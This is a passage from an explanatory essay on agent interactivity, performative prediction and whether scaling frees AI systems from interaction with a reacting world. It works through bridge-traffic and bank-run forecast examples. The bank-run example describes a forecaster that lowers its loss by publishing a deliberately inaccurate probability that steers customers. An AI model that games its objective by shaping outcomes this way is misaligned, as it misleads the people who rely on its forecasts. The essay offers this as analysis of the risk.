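K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour),

where behaviour includes both inputs and outputs, and K is the length of the shortest program that produces it. An agent that always does the same thing scores close to zero because its behaviour is simple. An agent that acts on coin tosses also scores close to zero, because its past does not help to predict its future. To score highly, an agent's behaviour has to be complex but follow from its experience.

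According to the first theorem, an agent's highest possible interactivity lies between αC and C, up to constants, where C is the agent's capacity and α is a fraction below one. Agents with more capacity can therefore reach higher interactivity, but every agent's capacity limits how much it can reach. According to the second theorem, an agent that seeks to maximize interactivity does worse if it stops learning.

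The second theorem replaces K with a practical score, which is the prediction errors of a frozen copy of the agent's predictor minus those of a copy that keeps learning. If the predictor stops learning, the two copies are identical and the score is zero by definition. The theorem therefore holds for agents that aim for a high score, and does not show that a weather forecaster has to keep learning. Kumar and colleagues' argument applies more directly to prediction.

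The experiment tested networks whose only input was their own previous actions. At each step, a network produced 1,000 numbers, which a simple predictor forecast while still learning. Deep linear networks, which can only add and scale their inputs before a final normalization, sustained their interactivity, and adding layers greatly increased it. Ordinary nonlinear networks produced actions with no predictable pattern, and their interactivity collapsed, perhaps partly because their training was unstable. So extra capacity helps only if the learning method can keep using it. But the experiment had no outside world, so it could not test whether the world is too big for an agent.

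### When other agents grow too

In the formal model, growth never lets an agent catch up with its environment, because the environment is infinite. In practice, whether an agent can catch up depends on what it has to predict. The atmosphere does not become more complicated as forecasters use more computing power, so a larger model can capture more of it. But markets, politics and software partly consist of other agents, which may also be growing.

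Suppose ten agents of equal capacity all become ten times larger. Each still has only one ninth of the combined capacity of the others. It can now represent more of their old behaviour, but their new behaviour may be more complex. Growing alone would give an agent an advantage in predicting the others that equal growth does not.

This limits exact prediction of everything the other agents do, but such prediction is rarely necessary. A shop can forecast how many customers will come tomorrow without modelling what any of them is thinking. Growth in compute, memory and complexity can still improve such forecasts, even when the customers also have better computers.

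### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Other agents can also react to a forecast. In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced a framework for this, called performative prediction. As Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, explain, a forecaster f then has an expected loss of

PR(f) = E_{z∼D(f)}[ℓ(f, z)],

where D(f) is the distribution of outcomes z when f is in use, and ℓ is the loss on one outcome. Changing the forecaster changes the outcomes as well as the predictions.

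Suppose a traffic app publishes the share p of commuters it expects to use a bridge the next day. Some people avoid the bridge if the app predicts crowds, so the actual share is 0.8 − 0.5p. Each day, the app forecasts the share it observed the day before. If it starts by forecasting 80%, the actual share is 40%. Forecasting 40% then leads to 60%, and the next shares are 50%, 55% and 52.5%. Each step halves the distance to 53.3%, where p = 0.8 − 0.5p. At this stable point the forecast comes true, so the app repeats it the next day.

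If people react more strongly, this procedure can fail. Suppose the actual share is 1.1 − 1.2p for forecasts between 10% and 90%. A forecast of 50% would come true, but an app that starts at 60% records 38%, then 64.4%, then 32.7%, and the swings grow by a fifth each day. An app given the formula could solve the equation and publish 50%.

The app can solve the equation by computation alone, but to learn the formula itYhas to issue forecasts and observe how drivers respond. Traffic records from before the app don't contain those responses, just as you couldn't tell from ordinary petrol prices which station copied the other. If the response is a straight line and there is no noise, observing it at two different forecasts is enough to find the formula. After that, the app needs more observations only if drivers change how they react.

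A forecaster that influences outcomes can also lower its loss by being wrong. Suppose a bank's customers follow the crowd. If the published probability of a withdrawal is p, each customer withdraws with probability 0.1 + 0.8p. A forecast of 50% would be accurate, with a loss of 1 bit per customer. A forecast of 4% would lead to an actual rate of about 13% and a loss of only 0.66 bits. Training a system solely to minimize this loss would favour the inaccurate forecast, because it makes customers easier to predict.

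### Can a model of other agents replace interaction?

Trivedi and colleagues argue that more compute, memory and architectural complexity cannot free a predictive system from its environment. Developers usually train AI systems as if the world did not react to them, but people, institutions and other programs adapt once a system is in use. For example, universities adopt software that detects AI-written text, students look for ways around it, and the universities revise their rules.

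A system is called self-undermining when changes that improve its performance in training make it worse in use. Such a change would help if everyone else's behaviour stayed fixed, but other people's responses can outweigh the gain if they are strong and harmful to the system. Neither condition always holds. For example, commuters who respond to the bridge forecast by staying away reduce congestion, and the app can still reach an accurate forecast.

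One reply is that a sufficiently capable system could predict these responses too. Trivedi and colleagues object, among other things, that people react to being predicted, so each forecast changes the situation it describes. But the bridge example shows that a forecast can account for the reaction and still come true, so the reaction alone doesn't rule out accurate prediction. Trivedi and colleagues accept that such equilibria between forecast and reaction exist, and their formal setting, with finitely many states and actions, always has at least one.

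However, more than one forecast may be able to come true. If everyone wants to drive on the same side of the road as everyone else, a forecast that all will drive on the left can come true, and so can a forecast that all will drive on the right. A predictor can't work out which side a country uses from these preferences alone, however much it computes, but it can find out by observing the country's traffic. A trusted forecaster could also bring about one of the outcomes by announcing it, but would then be choosing the outcome as well as predicting it.

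The objection about novelty is stronger. Nobody has records of how people respond to a system that has never existed, so a model trained on the past may have the wrong response curve and calculate the wrong equilibrium. Experience with similar systems can narrow the possibilities, and a small trial can narrow them further. Better modelling could therefore reduce the interaction needed, but it could eliminate it only if past responses determined the new ones.

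Trivedi and colleagues also point out that the number of possible combinations of behaviour quickly becomes too large to calculate. More compute can ease this problem, although other agents may also use more. Trivedi and colleagues add that people in open societies must be able to challenge important decisions, even when a system has predicted their behaviour correctly. This is a reason to let people take part in decisions, but it does not limit how accurate a forecast can be.
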